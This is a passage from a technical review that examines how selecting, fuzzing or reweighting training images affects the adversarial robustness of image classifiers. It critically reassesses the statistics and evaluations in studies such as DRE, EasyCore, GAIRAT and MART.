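Rahman and Eisty (2025), in *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning*, proposed a selection rule for when an engineer can see only a network's predictions. They train a small network to imitate the original, then make many slightly altered copies of the imitation, for instance by adding noise to its weights. They run each adversarial image through the copies one at a time and count how often a copy's prediction differs from the unaltered imitation's. As with Ma and colleagues' dropout rules, frequent differences suggest that the image lies near a decision boundary. A statistical test stops the count once the evidence is strong enough, and the images that pass the test earliest rank highest.

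They evaluated this rule on ResNet-20 and VGG-16 networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They attacked each network with FGSM or JSMA, adjusting the attack so that the network still classified 58% to 75% of the altered images correctly. They held out a random 10% of these images, retrained the network on a selection from the other 90%, and measured the change in accuracy on the held-out images.

Across 24 comparisons, random selection gave a larger accuracy gain than Rahman and Eisty's method in eight and a larger gain than DeepGini in 16. These results don't support their conclusion that their method gives consistently higher gains than the alternatives. The table shows average changes in accuracy, in percentage points, calculated from their results.

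| Selection rule | ResNet-20 | VGG-16 | All 24 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | +11.7 | +16.1 | +13.9 |
| Random selection | +9.2 | +14.1 | +11.7 |
| Rahman and Eisty's method | +13.1 | +4.6 | +8.8 |
| DeepGini | +8.9 | −1.5 | +3.7 |

Random selection had the second-highest average of the ten rules that Durán and colleagues tested. Neuron coverage had the highest, but they found it so unreliable that they advised against using it. The new method was better than random selection on ResNet-20 and much worse on VGG-16.

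A selection method can find more of a network's mistakes than random selection and still lead to lower accuracy after retraining. In one comparison under FGSM, using the VGG-16 network for MNIST, the new method and DeepGini each found 99.9% of the mistakes they could have found, while random selection found 92%. After retraining, accuracy on the held-out images fell by 9.7 points with the new method and 4.9 points with DeepGini, but rose by 18.9 points with random selection.

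Random selection should not get credit for the whole difference. A random subset finds mistakes in proportion to its size, so one that found 92% of them must have contained about 92% of the images. Rahman and Eisty gave every rule the same number of images, so any two subsets shared at least 84% of the pool, and the few images that differed are unlikely to explain a gap of 28.6 points. The retraining was probably unstable, so that small changes in the data or its order had large effects. Their figures for finding mistakes also include a rate of 1.06, which is impossible because a share cannot exceed 1. The results are good evidence that the new method has no reliable advantage in retraining, but they do little to show that random selection is better.

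### Fuzzing and the spread of starting images

*FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) reports the largest gains. It uses fuzzing, a software-testing technique that repeatedly alters valid inputs until the program fails. The fuzzer starts with test images that the network classifies correctly, called seeds, and changes their brightness or contrast or adds fog, rain or blur. It stores altered images that the network misclassifies as "corner cases", and keeps correctly classified ones for further changes if they increase a coverage measure.

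Vekariya and colleagues deliberately set no limit ε on how much an image could change, because fog or a change of lighting can alter every pixel a good deal. Their images are therefore not adversarial examples in the sense of small, bounded changes. I include the experiment here because they retrained a network on stored images that an earlier version got wrong, as in the other experiments.

They retrained each network on corner cases found with one coverage measure and tested it on corner cases found with other measures. Average accuracy on the test cases rose from 2.8% to 80.4% across four datasets. Accuracy started near zero because the fuzzer stores only inputs the network gets wrong, so almost any correct answer after retraining counts as a gain.

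They also compared three ways of choosing which seed to alter next:

- TensorFuzz mostly chooses from the most recently altered images;
- DeepHunter lowers an image's chance of selection each time it is altered;
- their own method, Equalized Sampling, stops returning to a seed once the fuzzer has altered it and its descendants 100 times.

On average, TensorFuzz found corner cases from 7% of the seeds, DeepHunter from 65% and Equalized Sampling from 78%. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, retraining with Equalized Sampling raised accuracy on corner cases by 84.05 points, which was 6.65 more than with DeepHunter and 60.10 more than with TensorFuzz. Retraining with TensorFuzz also lowered accuracy on the original CIFAR-100 test images by 42.77 points, while Equalized Sampling raised it by 3.42.

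The advantage over DeepHunter appeared only on CIFAR-100. On MNIST and GTSRB the two were almost equal, and on street-view house numbers DeepHunter was slightly ahead. The choice among seven coverage measures made little difference anywhere. Concentrating on a few seeds did hurt results, and the best method on CIFAR-100 spread its effort most evenly. A fuzzer that picks seeds purely at random would also spread its effort, but Vekariya and colleagues did not include one in the comparison.

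Their test is easier than it appears because the training and test cases, though different images, were made from the same pool of test photographs. For CIFAR-100, 923,289 corner cases came from at most 7,400 original photographs, or seeds, which is about 125 per seed. Equalized Sampling used up to 99.4% of these seeds, so the training data contained altered versions of nearly every photograph behind the test cases. A network could do well by learning what those particular photographs look like. This may be why the retrained network classified 85.4% of the corner cases correctly, while the original network classified only 74% of clean photographs correctly.

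The same overlap affects the check on clean accuracy. Vekariya and colleagues retrained on altered copies of the original test images, which may explain part of the 3.42-point gain. They call the original test set an independent benchmark because they did not retrain on the unaltered images. A fairer comparison would draw the training and testing seeds from separate sets of photographs.

### What the test images have in common with the training images

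The experiments differ in how far the test departs from the training.

| Study | How the researchers altered the training images | How they altered the test images | Network they used to make the test images | Original images shared by training and test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | FGSM, BIM, JSMA, C&W | The same four attacks | The old one | Probably some |
| Durán and colleagues, early version | FGSM | FGSM | The old one | No |
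| Durán and colleagues, journal version | FGSM, BIM, C&W | The same three attacks | The old one | No |
| Rahman and Eisty | FGSM or JSMA | The same attack | The old one | No |
| Vekariya and colleagues | Weather, blur, lighting and similar changes | The same kinds of change, found with other coverage measures | The old one | Nearly all, on CIFAR-100 |

The early test by Durán and colleagues fairly measures whether a network generalises to new images altered by a known method, because the network has never seen the test images in any form. But a network could pass it by learning to recognise the pattern that the method leaves. FGSM shifts pixel values up or down by equal steps, which adds a faint and rather regular pattern to the image. A network trained on thousands of such images may learn to ignore that pattern without becoming any harder to fool with a different one.

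A test with a new attack method would solve only part of the problem if the researchers ran the attack against the old network. The examples would be unfamiliar, but they would still exploit the old network's weaknesses.

### Why the gain can vanish under a fresh attack

A network with two inputs is enough to show how this happens. Suppose it multiplies the inputs x₁ and x₂ by weights w₁ and w₂, adds the results, and predicts class A if the total is positive:

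score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Take an input (0.5, 0.5) that belongs to class A, and let the attacker change each value by at most ε = 0.2.

The old network has weights (2, −1), so its score is 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 and its prediction is correct. To lower the score as much as possible, the attacker reduces the first value and increases the second. The network misclassifies the resulting input, (0.3, 0.7), because its score is 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1. An engineer stores this example with its correct label and retrains the network on it.

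Suppose that retraining changes the weights to (−1, 2). The stored example now scores −0.3 + 1.4 = 1.1, and the original input still scores 0.5. Accuracy on the stored set has risen from 0% to 100% with no loss of clean accuracy. But the attacker can now do the opposite, increasing the first value and reducing the second to get (0.7, 0.3). This input scores −0.7 + 0.6 = −0.1, so the network is wrong again.

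| Weights | Score on the original | Score on the stored example | Score under the best fresh attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old network (2, −1) | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Retrained network (−1, 2) | 0.5 | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| Robust network (1, 1) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The last row shows that a robust solution exists. Retraining on the stored example could have found it, but the training data didn't require it. An attacker can lower the score by up to ε(|w₁| + |w₂|). For both the old and retrained networks, this is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, which is more than their score of 0.5. Retraining changed the direction in which the attack succeeds, but not how much the attack can lower the score.

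A second round of attack and retraining solves this small case. If a network of this kind classifies both (0.3, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.3) correctly, adding the two conditions shows that w₁ + w₂ must be positive, so no permitted change can fool the network. An image has thousands of values, so an attack can change it in far more directions, and a real network's response to those values is not a simple sum. Adversarial training therefore runs the attack again at every step.

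For this reason the gain can vanish, but it may not always. Networks often share weaknesses, as Szegedy and colleagues found when changes made to fool one network also fooled another. Retraining that repairs a shared weakness would also help against a fresh attack. Just one more run of FGSM, against the retrained network, would have shown how much of the 36-point gain on traffic signs survives.

A weak fresh attack could still make a network look more robust than it is. Retraining on FGSM images may teach a network to resist that single-step attack while leaving it open to one that takes many steps. The difference between attacks can be large, as with the network that Croce and Hein's first attack barely affected and their second broke completely.

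### The case for a stored test

One good reason to test on stored examples is that it saves computation. Durán and colleagues cite the computation needed to make adversarial images as a reason for using fewer of them. Their journal experiment retrained 1,800 networks, covering five datasets, three set-ups, six orderings and 20 amounts of data. With a stored set, they needed to attack only one network per dataset. However, their main results concern the 90 best networks, and attacking just those would have taken far less computation than attacking all 1,800.

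Selecting among stored adversarial examples can save only training time, minus the time needed to score the images. It doesn't reduce the number of attacks, because a rule can score an adversarial image only after someone has made it. It doesn't reduce labelling either, because each altered image keeps the label of its original. Durán and colleagues needed under a minute per dataset to calculate entropy or DeepGini scores, but almost seven hours for neuron coverage on CIFAR-10.

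A stored set also gives every network the same test. Fresh attacks produce different images for each network, so one network may look more robust only because the attack's search happened to go badly. Feng and colleagues wanted to compare selection rules, and a common set of difficult images is useful for that whether or not it measures robustness. In effect, the adversarial examples stand in for the hard natural images that their accurate networks rarely encountered.

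Engineers who fix a software fault rerun the failed test to check that the fault is gone. Stored adversarial examples serve the same purpose, and a network that still misclassifies them has not improved. They can also represent a real threat. An attacker who has an old version of a network but cannot query the new one would have to make examples against the old version and hope they still work. Accuracy on a stored set measures how well the retrained network resists that attacker, provided the attacker uses the same methods.

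Finally, robust accuracy can't be higher than accuracy on a stored set made from the same images at the same limit, so a bad result on a stored set is conclusive even though a good one isn't. In one of Rahman and Eisty's comparisons, retraining on DeepGini's selection lowered a VGG-16 network's accuracy on altered clothing images by 31.8 points, from about 75% to about 43%. Even without a fresh attack, this shows that the network's robust accuracy on those images is at most about 43%.

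## Choosing which inputs to use in adversarial training

Adversarial training attacks the current network at every step, so it avoids the main weakness of a stored set. It still needs labelled images to start from, and someone has to choose which ones to label. Guo and colleagues compared random selection with ten of the usual selection rules, and random selection produced more robust networks than any of them. The journal version, *DRE* by Guo, Hu and colleagues (2022), contains the same experiments and figures.

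### The rules with ordinary training

Guo and colleagues trained LeNet-5 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, VGG8 on the street-view house numbers (SVHN), and VGG16, ResNet18 and PreActResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Each run started with 200 or 1,000 labelled images drawn at random and added 200 or 500 per stage. The CIFAR-10 runs had 48 stages and ended with 25,000 images, half of the training set. The MNIST runs ended with 5,000 of the 60,000 training images. They repeated everything three times, training 15,105 networks in total.

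Seven of the ten rules are familiar from the earlier experiments: entropy, entropy with dropout, DeepGini, lowest top probability, margin, MCP and DeepFool distance. The other three are:

- BALD, which uses dropout to find images on which ten runs of the network disagree although each is confident;
- expected gradient length (EGL), which selects images that would change the network's weights most, averaged over the possible labels;
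- Core-set, which selects images far from those already labelled.

With ordinary training on clean images, careful selection raised clean accuracy, as expected. On CIFAR-10, VGG16 reached a clean accuracy of 93.45% with DeepGini and 91.09% with random selection. AutoAttack, limited to changes of 8/255, then reduced accuracy to 0.11% and 0.16%, about six and eight of the 5,000 test images. No selection rule exceeded 0.20% under attack on any pair.

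Alqithami (2026), in *CÆNL*, found the same on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Once 60% of the pool was labelled, networks averaged 71.46% clean accuracy with entropy selection and 69.29% with random selection. The best of 12 methods reached 73.36% by combining entropy selection with a penalty that keeps the network's representations of images in the same class close together. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, no method averaged more than 0.017% accuracy.

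Scores this low show that none of the selection rules protects a normally trained network against an attack of the usual size, but they can't be used to rank the rules. The differences Hu and colleagues found between rules appeared under weaker attacks.

### The rules with adversarial training

Guo and colleagues then repeated the selection with adversarial training. At each stage, they used the rule to choose clean images, took the annotators' labels from the dataset, and trained the network on PGD-altered versions of all the labelled images instead of the originals. They attacked the resulting networks with PGD, Square Attack and AutoAttack.

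Robust accuracy now ranged from 2.35% to 63.85%, a wide enough range to compare the rules. The table shows robust accuracy (%) under AutoAttack at the end of the runs.

| Dataset and network | DeepGini | Best of the ten rules | Random selection | All training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 51.23 | 56.55 (BALD) | 63.85 | 76.17 |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-5 | 18.08 | 28.51 (BALD) | 31.90 | 34.06 |
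| SVHN, VGG8 | 23.25 | 25.32 (BALD) | 28.17 | 35.94 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 28.19 | 35.48 (DeepFool) | 35.70 | 40.71 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 32.67 | 36.91 (DeepFool) | 37.38 | 42.65 |
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet18 | 31.83 | 34.83 (BALD) | 36.75 | 42.65 |

DeepGini trailed random selection by 4.7 to 13.8 points in robustness. Unlike in ordinary training, it usually had lower clean accuracy too. On SVHN, its network classified 72.27% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 81.28% for random selection. The other rules based only on output probabilities had similar problems. Choosing uncertain images therefore generally did not help here even with clean accuracy, which it is meant to improve by teaching the network more.

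DeepFool distance did much better on CIFAR-10. With VGG16, its clean accuracy was 8.08 points higher than that of random selection, and its robust accuracy was only 0.22 points lower. With ResNet18, clean accuracy was 5.78 points higher and robust accuracy 0.47 points lower. An engineer who cares about both measures could reasonably prefer it to random selection on those two networks, although its robust accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was only 18.11%.

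Measured robust accuracy depends heavily on the attack. The Fashion-MNIST network trained on all the data had a robust accuracy of 64.18% under PGD, the attack used in its training, but only 34.01% under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Random selection still did better under all three attacks.

### How certain the ranking is

Guo and colleagues ran 180 statistical tests, comparing random selection with each of the ten rules on six pairs under three attacks. All 180 favoured random selection, with p-values from 8.15 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.0095, but the evidence is weaker than these figures suggest.

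They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether one side of a set of paired results is consistently higher. Each pair comes from one stage of a run. The smallest p-value matches a one-sided test in which all 48 stages of a CIFAR-10 run favour the same side. The test treats every stage as independent evidence, but the last two stages of such a run share 24,500 of 25,000 images, and each network continues from the weights of the one before. An early advantage, even a lucky one, can carry through dozens of stages.

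A more cautious count uses only the final result for each of the six pairs of dataset and network, and random selection beat every rule on all six. A rule that was as good as random selection would lose all six with probability 1/64 (about 1.6%), or slightly more often because three of the pairs share a dataset. Together with the size of the gaps, this is good evidence that DeepGini and entropy are worse than random selection. The evidence against DeepFool distance is much weaker on CIFAR-10, where the gaps of 0.22 and 0.47 points amount to 11 and 24 test images.

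The tests also cover whole runs, so they don't show that random selection led at every stage. On VGG16, for example, EGL was slightly ahead after a third of the stages, with a robust accuracy of 29.62% compared with 29.47% for random selection.

### Two oddities in the set-up

With ordinary training, all three CIFAR-10 networks had higher clean accuracy when trained on images chosen by any of the 11 selection methods than when trained on the full dataset. VGG16, for example, reached 91.09% when trained on 25,000 random images and 89.75% when trained on all 50,000. Adversarial training showed a similar pattern. VGG16 reached 78.11% when trained on images selected by DeepFool distance and 69.54% when trained on the full dataset.

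A network shouldn't learn more from half of a dataset than from all of it, so the networks trained in stages probably received more training in total. I suspected the same in the results of Hu and colleagues. The comparison among selection rules would still be valid, since all of them used the same stages, but the full-data figures in the table would be too low. Labelling only part of the data would then reduce performance more than the table shows.

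It is also odd that both versions of the paper report a limit of ε = 0.3 on pixel changes in adversarial training for all four datasets. This limit is common for MNIST, but on SVHN and CIFAR-10 it is nearly ten times the 8/255 used in the evaluation. With a limit of 0.3, an attacker could turn every pixel value between 0.2 and 0.8 into the same mid-grey, which would erase most of a typical photograph.

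A network trained on such images should learn very little, yet the full-data VGG16 had a robust accuracy of 40.71%, close to the 44.04% that Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored under AutoAttack. The value of 0.3 is therefore probably a mistake in the paper, perhaps copied from the MNIST settings along with the step size and number of steps, which are also the same. The code that Guo and colleagues released should show which value they used. If they did train at 0.3, the rules may rank differently at the usual limit.

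### Does an unrepresentative selection explain the result?

Guo and colleagues attribute the advantage of random selection to representativeness. A random set has roughly the same mix of images as the pool, whereas a rule such as entropy fills the training set with one kind of image. To test this, they measured how far each rule's selection departed from the pool and checked whether larger departures went with lower robustness.

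They computed the entropy of the network's prediction for every image, then made one histogram with 50 intervals for the selected images and another for the whole pool. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures the difference between the two. If P and Q are the shares of images in each interval, and M is their average, then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ Pⱼ log(Pⱼ/Mⱼ) + ½ Σ Qⱼ log(Qⱼ/Mⱼ)

With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 for identical histograms and 1 for histograms that don't overlap. If 80% of the images in a pool have low entropy and 20% have high entropy, a selection with the same proportions has a divergence of 0, and a selection of only high-entropy images has a divergence of 0.61.

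At each stage, the researchers calculated the correlation between divergence and robust accuracy across the 11 selection methods. For VGG8 on SVHN under AutoAttack, the correlation was negative at all 18 stages, averaging −0.65 and reaching −0.84 at its strongest. When they used margin instead of entropy, the correlation was weaker, averaging −0.56. They describe the bias of the selection rules as "the cause" of their lower robustness.

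A correlation across 11 methods can't establish that. At a single stage, the correlation must exceed about 0.60 in magnitude to be significant at the 5% level, and the average is only just above that. Random selection is also one of the 11 methods, and it has almost no bias and the highest robust accuracy, so part of the correlation comes from the result it is meant to explain.

The most biased selection rules all favor uncertain images. The correlation between bias and harm would therefore look the same if the harm came from having too many hard images in the training set, whether or not the set resembled the pool. Separating these explanations requires a selection that is equally unrepresentative but favors easy images.

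### A rule that copies the pool

Guo and colleagues built their own rule, density-based robust sampling with entropy (DRE), on the idea of representativeness. It works as follows:

1. Train a network on a small random set of labelled images.
2. Compute the entropy of its prediction for every unlabelled image.
3. Divide the range of entropy values into 50 intervals and find the share of the pool in each.
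4. From interval j, draw nⱼ = n × (share of the pool in interval j) images at random, where n is the number of labels for this stage.
5. Label these images, add them to the training set and continue adversarial training on the whole set.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the labelling budget runs out.

If 20% of the pool falls into one interval and the stage allows 500 labels, DRE draws exactly 100 images from that interval. Random selection would also draw 100 on average, with a typical deviation of about nine. DRE is therefore stratified sampling, which is random selection without this fluctuation.

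The table shows how much DRE changed robust accuracy under AutoAttack compared with random selection, in percentage points.

| Dataset and network | After a third of the stages | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | +1.90 | +3.84 |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-5 | −0.32 | +1.89 |
| SVHN, VGG8 | −0.24 | +1.64 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | +1.36 | −0.39 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | +1.06 | +1.28 |
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet18 | +0.75 | +1.11 |

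The paper's summary gives larger numbers, including an improvement of "up to 24.40%", which compares DRE with EGL on MNIST after a third of the stages. The largest gain over random selection is 3.84 points, and the average gain at the end is 1.6 points.

DRE did better on five of the six pairs at the end. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favourable to DRE would occur about 11% of the time. Guo and colleagues report much smaller p-values, but they again treat stages as independent. The preprint reports negligible variation among the three repeats but gives no measure of spread. The test set adds further uncertainty, since a robust accuracy of 37% measured on 5,000 images has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points.

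The gain on MNIST is also hard to reconcile with the explanation that resemblance to the pool is what matters. Random selection already matches the pool apart from small fluctuations, which shrink relative to the total as the labelled set grows, so correcting them should help only slightly. Either robustness is surprisingly sensitive to small imbalances or some of the gain is chance. Still, DRE needs little compute, because it runs the network only once on each unlabelled image, and it rarely scored more than a fraction of a point below random selection.

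### Retraining a finished network

Guo and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to ordinary retraining than the earlier ones, which built up a training set from almost nothing. They trained a network on the full training set, used each rule to select between 1% and 10% of the test images, made adversarial examples from those images, and retrained on the original data plus these examples. They then attacked the retrained networks with AutoAttack. The stored-set experiments had not included a fresh attack like this.

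They report that DRE gave higher robust accuracy in 116 of 144 cases, by up to 8.21 points. The detailed results cover budgets of 1% and 4% and allow only 132 comparisons with the other 11 methods, so the 144 cases must come from a different set. DRE won 128 of the 132. The 8.21-point lead was over random selection on Fashion-MNIST at the 4% budget. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, DRE led random selection by 0.07 to 1.37 points.

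In this experiment, random selection lost its advantage over the older rules, beating all ten in only two of the 12 combinations of network and budget. On Fashion-MNIST it came last at both budgets, with robust accuracies of 29.55% and 28.43%, compared with 32.71% and 32.03% for MCP. So the finding that random selection is best for adversarial training that starts with little data doesn't necessarily hold for retraining a network already trained on a full dataset.

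But this experiment is a poor test of any selection rule. With VGG16 on CIFAR-10, adding 1% of the test images, at most 100, raised clean accuracy from 69.54% to about 76% whichever rule was used, and robust accuracy rose by two to three points. Adding a hundred images to 50,000 can't account for most of that change, so the extra rounds of training probably do. Retraining the network for equally long with no new images would have shown how much the selection contributed.

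The text also describes the starting networks as ordinarily trained, but the baseline figures are for adversarially trained ones. ResNet18 and PreActResNet18 have the same robust accuracies after retraining, to two decimal places, for all 12 methods at both budgets, which must be a copying error. The journal version has the same duplication. In practice the experiment covers five networks, and DRE has a clear advantage only on the two LeNet-5 networks.

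### What happens when only easy images remain

Later experiments do not repeat the full comparison of Guo and colleagues, but one bears directly on their explanation. Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *The Easy Path to Robustness*, trained networks on the easiest images and discarded the rest. They measured the hardness of an image x with label y as the average size of the loss gradient over N rounds of training:

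hardness(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖∇ₓL(θᵢ, x, y)‖₂

Here θᵢ stands for the weights after round i. A small gradient means that small changes to the image barely affect the loss. Ramesh and colleagues argue that such images are typical of their class and lie far from the decision boundary. Hard images lie near other classes, so the network has to bend its boundary around them, which also brings the boundary closer to the easy images.

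The method, EasyCore, was tested with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that adds a penalty when an attack changes the network's output. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for a ResNet18 trained with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Share of training set kept | CIFAR-10, easiest | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-100, easiest | CIFAR-100, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28.41 | 23.83 | 11.94 | 7.04 |
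| 20% | 38.71 | 36.27 | 19.90 | 14.05 |
| 40% | 44.50 | 42.46 | 23.52 | 19.15 |
| 60% | 48.01 | 46.27 | 25.53 | 22.40 |

The easiest images beat random ones in 18 of 19 comparisons, including those with a smaller training limit and those on ImageNet-100. A set with no hard images is about as unrepresentative of the pool as a set with only hard images, so being unrepresentative can't be what lowers robustness in general. The two studies are easier to reconcile if hard images are themselves poor data for adversarial training when the training set is small. Random selection would then beat DeepGini because it includes fewer hard images.

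This reading calls for caution because Ramesh and colleagues attacked their networks with 20 steps of PGD, and AutoAttack might narrow the gaps. Their hardness score also uses the correct labels, so selecting images by it can remove mislabelled ones, which would help for a different reason. Because the score requires a label for every image, EasyCore saves training time but doesn't reduce annotation work. Unlabelled images could be ranked by low entropy instead, but that is a different rule with less evidence so far.

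With ordinary training, selecting easy images lowered clean accuracy and raised robust accuracy, the opposite of selecting hard ones. On 60% of CIFAR-10, the easiest images gave a clean accuracy of 89.57%, compared with 93.30% for random images. Under PGD attacks limited to a tenth of the usual change, they gave a robust accuracy of 56.11%, compared with 49.51%. The pattern did not hold at the 20% share, where random images did better.

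### Selecting by gradients or by failures under attack

Some methods beat random selection by using information from the attack itself. In *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training*, Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2022) chose subsets whose combined training gradient, computed on adversarial examples, approximates that of the full dataset. These subsets are also chosen to be representative, but by gradient instead of entropy. The method made adversarial training two to three times faster, with a slight loss of clean and robust accuracy. Their earlier paper, *ℓ∞-Robustness and Beyond* (2021), reported lower robust error than with random subsets at every subset size compared.

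Their method normally begins with a period of training on all the data. When Ramesh and colleagues tested two related versions without this period, robust accuracy was lower than with random selection in seven of eight comparisons on CIFAR-100 and four of eight on CIFAR-10. In gradient matching, the network may therefore need some robustness before its gradients are useful for choosing inputs. Like EasyCore, the method needs labels for the whole dataset.

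*Beyond Uniform Sampling* (2026) reports a more favourable result for targeting weaknesses, though for a different kind of network. It tested neural operators, which map one function to another, such as the initial state of a physical system to a later state. Their errors are numerical rather than wrong classes. Error under attack was 12.15% after standard training, 4.53% after training on a balanced mix that included perturbed inputs, and 1.74% when new data targeted weaknesses found in the network. The targeted data also gave the lowest error on clean inputs, 1.69%.

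DeepGini and entropy, by contrast, score clean images before any attack, and the network can classify a clean image confidently even if that image is easy to attack. The targeted method for neural operators also adjusts the share of smooth inputs to protect performance on clean data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of targeting. A closer test for image classifiers would keep the mix of clean and altered inputs fixed and vary only whether engineers choose the images at random or by how the current network fails under attack.

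## Giving hard inputs more weight during adversarial training

Once people have labelled a set of images, an engineer can keep all of them and still make some count for more during training. Ordinary adversarial training minimises the average loss on the altered images. A weighted version multiplies each image's loss by a weight wᵢ:

(1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

Here δᵢ is the change that the attack finds for image i. Selection is the special case in which some weights are zero and the rest are equal. Raising the weights of hard images gave large gains under PGD, but the best-known of these gains disappeared under a slightly different attack. Lowering the weights has given small gains under AutoAttack.

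### How GAIRAT sets the weights

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, argued for giving more weight to images close to the decision boundary, so that the network uses its capacity on them. They found that networks large enough to fit every clean training image still couldn't fit the adversarial versions in 100 rounds of training. A network needs far more capacity to classify a whole region around each image correctly than to classify the image alone.

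Their method, GAIRAT, runs PGD for K steps on each training image and counts the steps the image withstands before the network misclassifies it. This count, κ, is 0 for an image that the network gets wrong before any attack and K for one that withstands every step. The weight is

w = ½ [1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K))]

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and λ is a constant that makes the weights more or less equal. With the settings of the main experiment, λ = 0 and K = 10, the formula gives these weights:

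| Steps withstood (κ) | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.500 | 0.018 | 0.00005 |

In GAIRAT, an image that the network misclassifies before the attack begins counts about 22,000 times as much as one that withstands all ten attack steps. GAIRAT rescales the weights within each batch, so the hard images get nearly all of the weight in training. It applies the weights only in the second half of training, because κ, the number of steps an image withstands, reveals little about the image while the network still performs poorly.

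Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained a large network on CIFAR-10 five times with each method and reported the median robust accuracy (%). The limit on changes to the input was 0.031, almost exactly 8/255.

| Network tested | Attack | Equal weights | GAIRAT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best round of training | PGD, 20 steps | 51.96 | 57.81 | +5.85 |
| Best round of training | PGD, 40 steps from each of 5 starts | 51.28 | 55.61 | +4.33 |
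| Last round of training | PGD, 20 steps | 46.73 | 53.76 | +7.03 |
| Last round of training | PGD, 40 steps from each of 5 starts | 46.08 | 50.32 | +4.24 |

Clean accuracy fell by only about one point. However, the gain was smaller under the more thorough attack, which suggests that part of it depended on the attack. In the paper's appendix, a C&W attack on a smaller network reduced robust accuracy to about 40% with either method, so little or no gain remained.

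### A change to the attack removes the gain

A network gives each class a raw score, called a logit, before computing probabilities. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) multiplied all the logits by a constant α when computing the attack's loss, and otherwise left PGD unchanged. This scaling changes only the gradient that the attack follows. The network's predictions stay the same because the highest logit remains the highest.

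They tried values of α between 0.01 and 100. The attack worked best at α = 10 against GAIRAT and at α = 1, which is plain PGD, against an ordinary adversarially trained network. The table gives robust accuracy (%).

| Training | 20 steps, α = 1 | 20 steps, α = 10 | 5 × 40 steps, α = 1 | 5 × 40 steps, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 46.73 | 52.61 | 46.08 | 49.96 |
| GAIRAT | 53.76 | 43.89 | 50.32 | 43.27 |

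The fair comparison uses the attack that harms each network most. This gives 46.08% for equal weights and 43.27% for GAIRAT, so GAIRAT's gain disappears and it falls 2.8 points behind. The exact size of the deficit is uncertain, because Hitaj and colleagues took the α = 1 figures from the original paper and measured the others themselves on a GAIRAT network they had retrained. The GAIRAT network still kept most of the robustness that adversarial training normally gives.

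Hitaj and colleagues attribute the false gain to gradient masking, where the network's gradients don't lead an attack to changes to the input that would cause an error, even though such changes exist. They say that scaling the logits gives the attack a stronger gradient. But PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so a stronger gradient helps only where the gradient had vanished, and a change in the gradient's direction may matter more.

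An attack on cross-entropy pushes the correct class's logit down and pushes each other logit up in proportion to that class's probability. Suppose the logits are 1.0 for the correct class, 0.8 for its closest rival and 0 for the other eight classes. The rival then gets only 22% of the upward push, although raising its logit is the easiest way to cause a mistake. With α = 10, it gets 99.7%. GAIRAT could well produce logits this close together, because it gives almost no weight to images that already withstand the attack, so training does little to make the network more confident about them.

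The usual way to check whether an attack is too weak is to add more steps. GAIRAT passed this check when Zhang, Zhu and colleagues ran PGD with up to 100 steps and found that robust accuracy had stopped falling. But more steps don't necessarily correct a search that is heading in the wrong direction.

Hitaj and colleagues didn't run AutoAttack, though they expected it to expose the same weakness. The GAIRAT paper contains one AutoAttack result, for a variant trained with 500,000 additional images. Its robust accuracy was 59.64%, compared with 59.53% for an earlier method that used the same additional images without the new weights, a difference of 11 images in a test set of 10,000.

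This variant doesn't really test the idea of giving hard inputs more weight. It made two adversarial versions of each image, one with PGD and one with C&W, and weighted them w and 1 − w. Because each image's two weights add up to 1, a hard image counted no more than an easy one.

The GAIRAT paper doesn't respond directly to Hitaj and colleagues, but it concedes in its conclusion that the method resists PGD better than other attacks. It argues that a defence trained against one attack can't be expected to resist them all. That is true in general, but it doesn't explain the size of GAIRAT's drop in robust accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was also trained only against PGD, and AutoAttack lowered its reported robust accuracy by just three points.

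### MART: extra weight on stable outputs

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) used extra weight for a different purpose. They adversarially trained a small network on CIFAR-10 until it classified 87% of the clean training images correctly. They then took the 13% it misclassified and an equal number that it classified correctly. They retrained the same network several times, changing how they treated one group at a time, and attacked each retrained network with 20 steps of PGD.

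Leaving the misclassified images unaltered during training sharply reduced robustness, while leaving the correctly classified ones unaltered had little effect. Replacing PGD with the weaker FGSM made almost no difference for the misclassified group but reduced robustness somewhat for the correctly classified group. Adding a penalty for outputs that change under attack helped with both groups, but more with the misclassified one.

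Wang and colleagues take the first result to suggest that a network needs its misclassified images, even though it can lose some of the others. But their experiment kept those images in the training set. The network still had to fit these difficult images but wasn't trained to be robust in the region around them, which may do more harm than removing them.

They built the penalty into a method called MART, whose loss for an image x and its altered version x′ is

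loss = BCE(x′, y) + λ · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)) · (1 − p_y(x))

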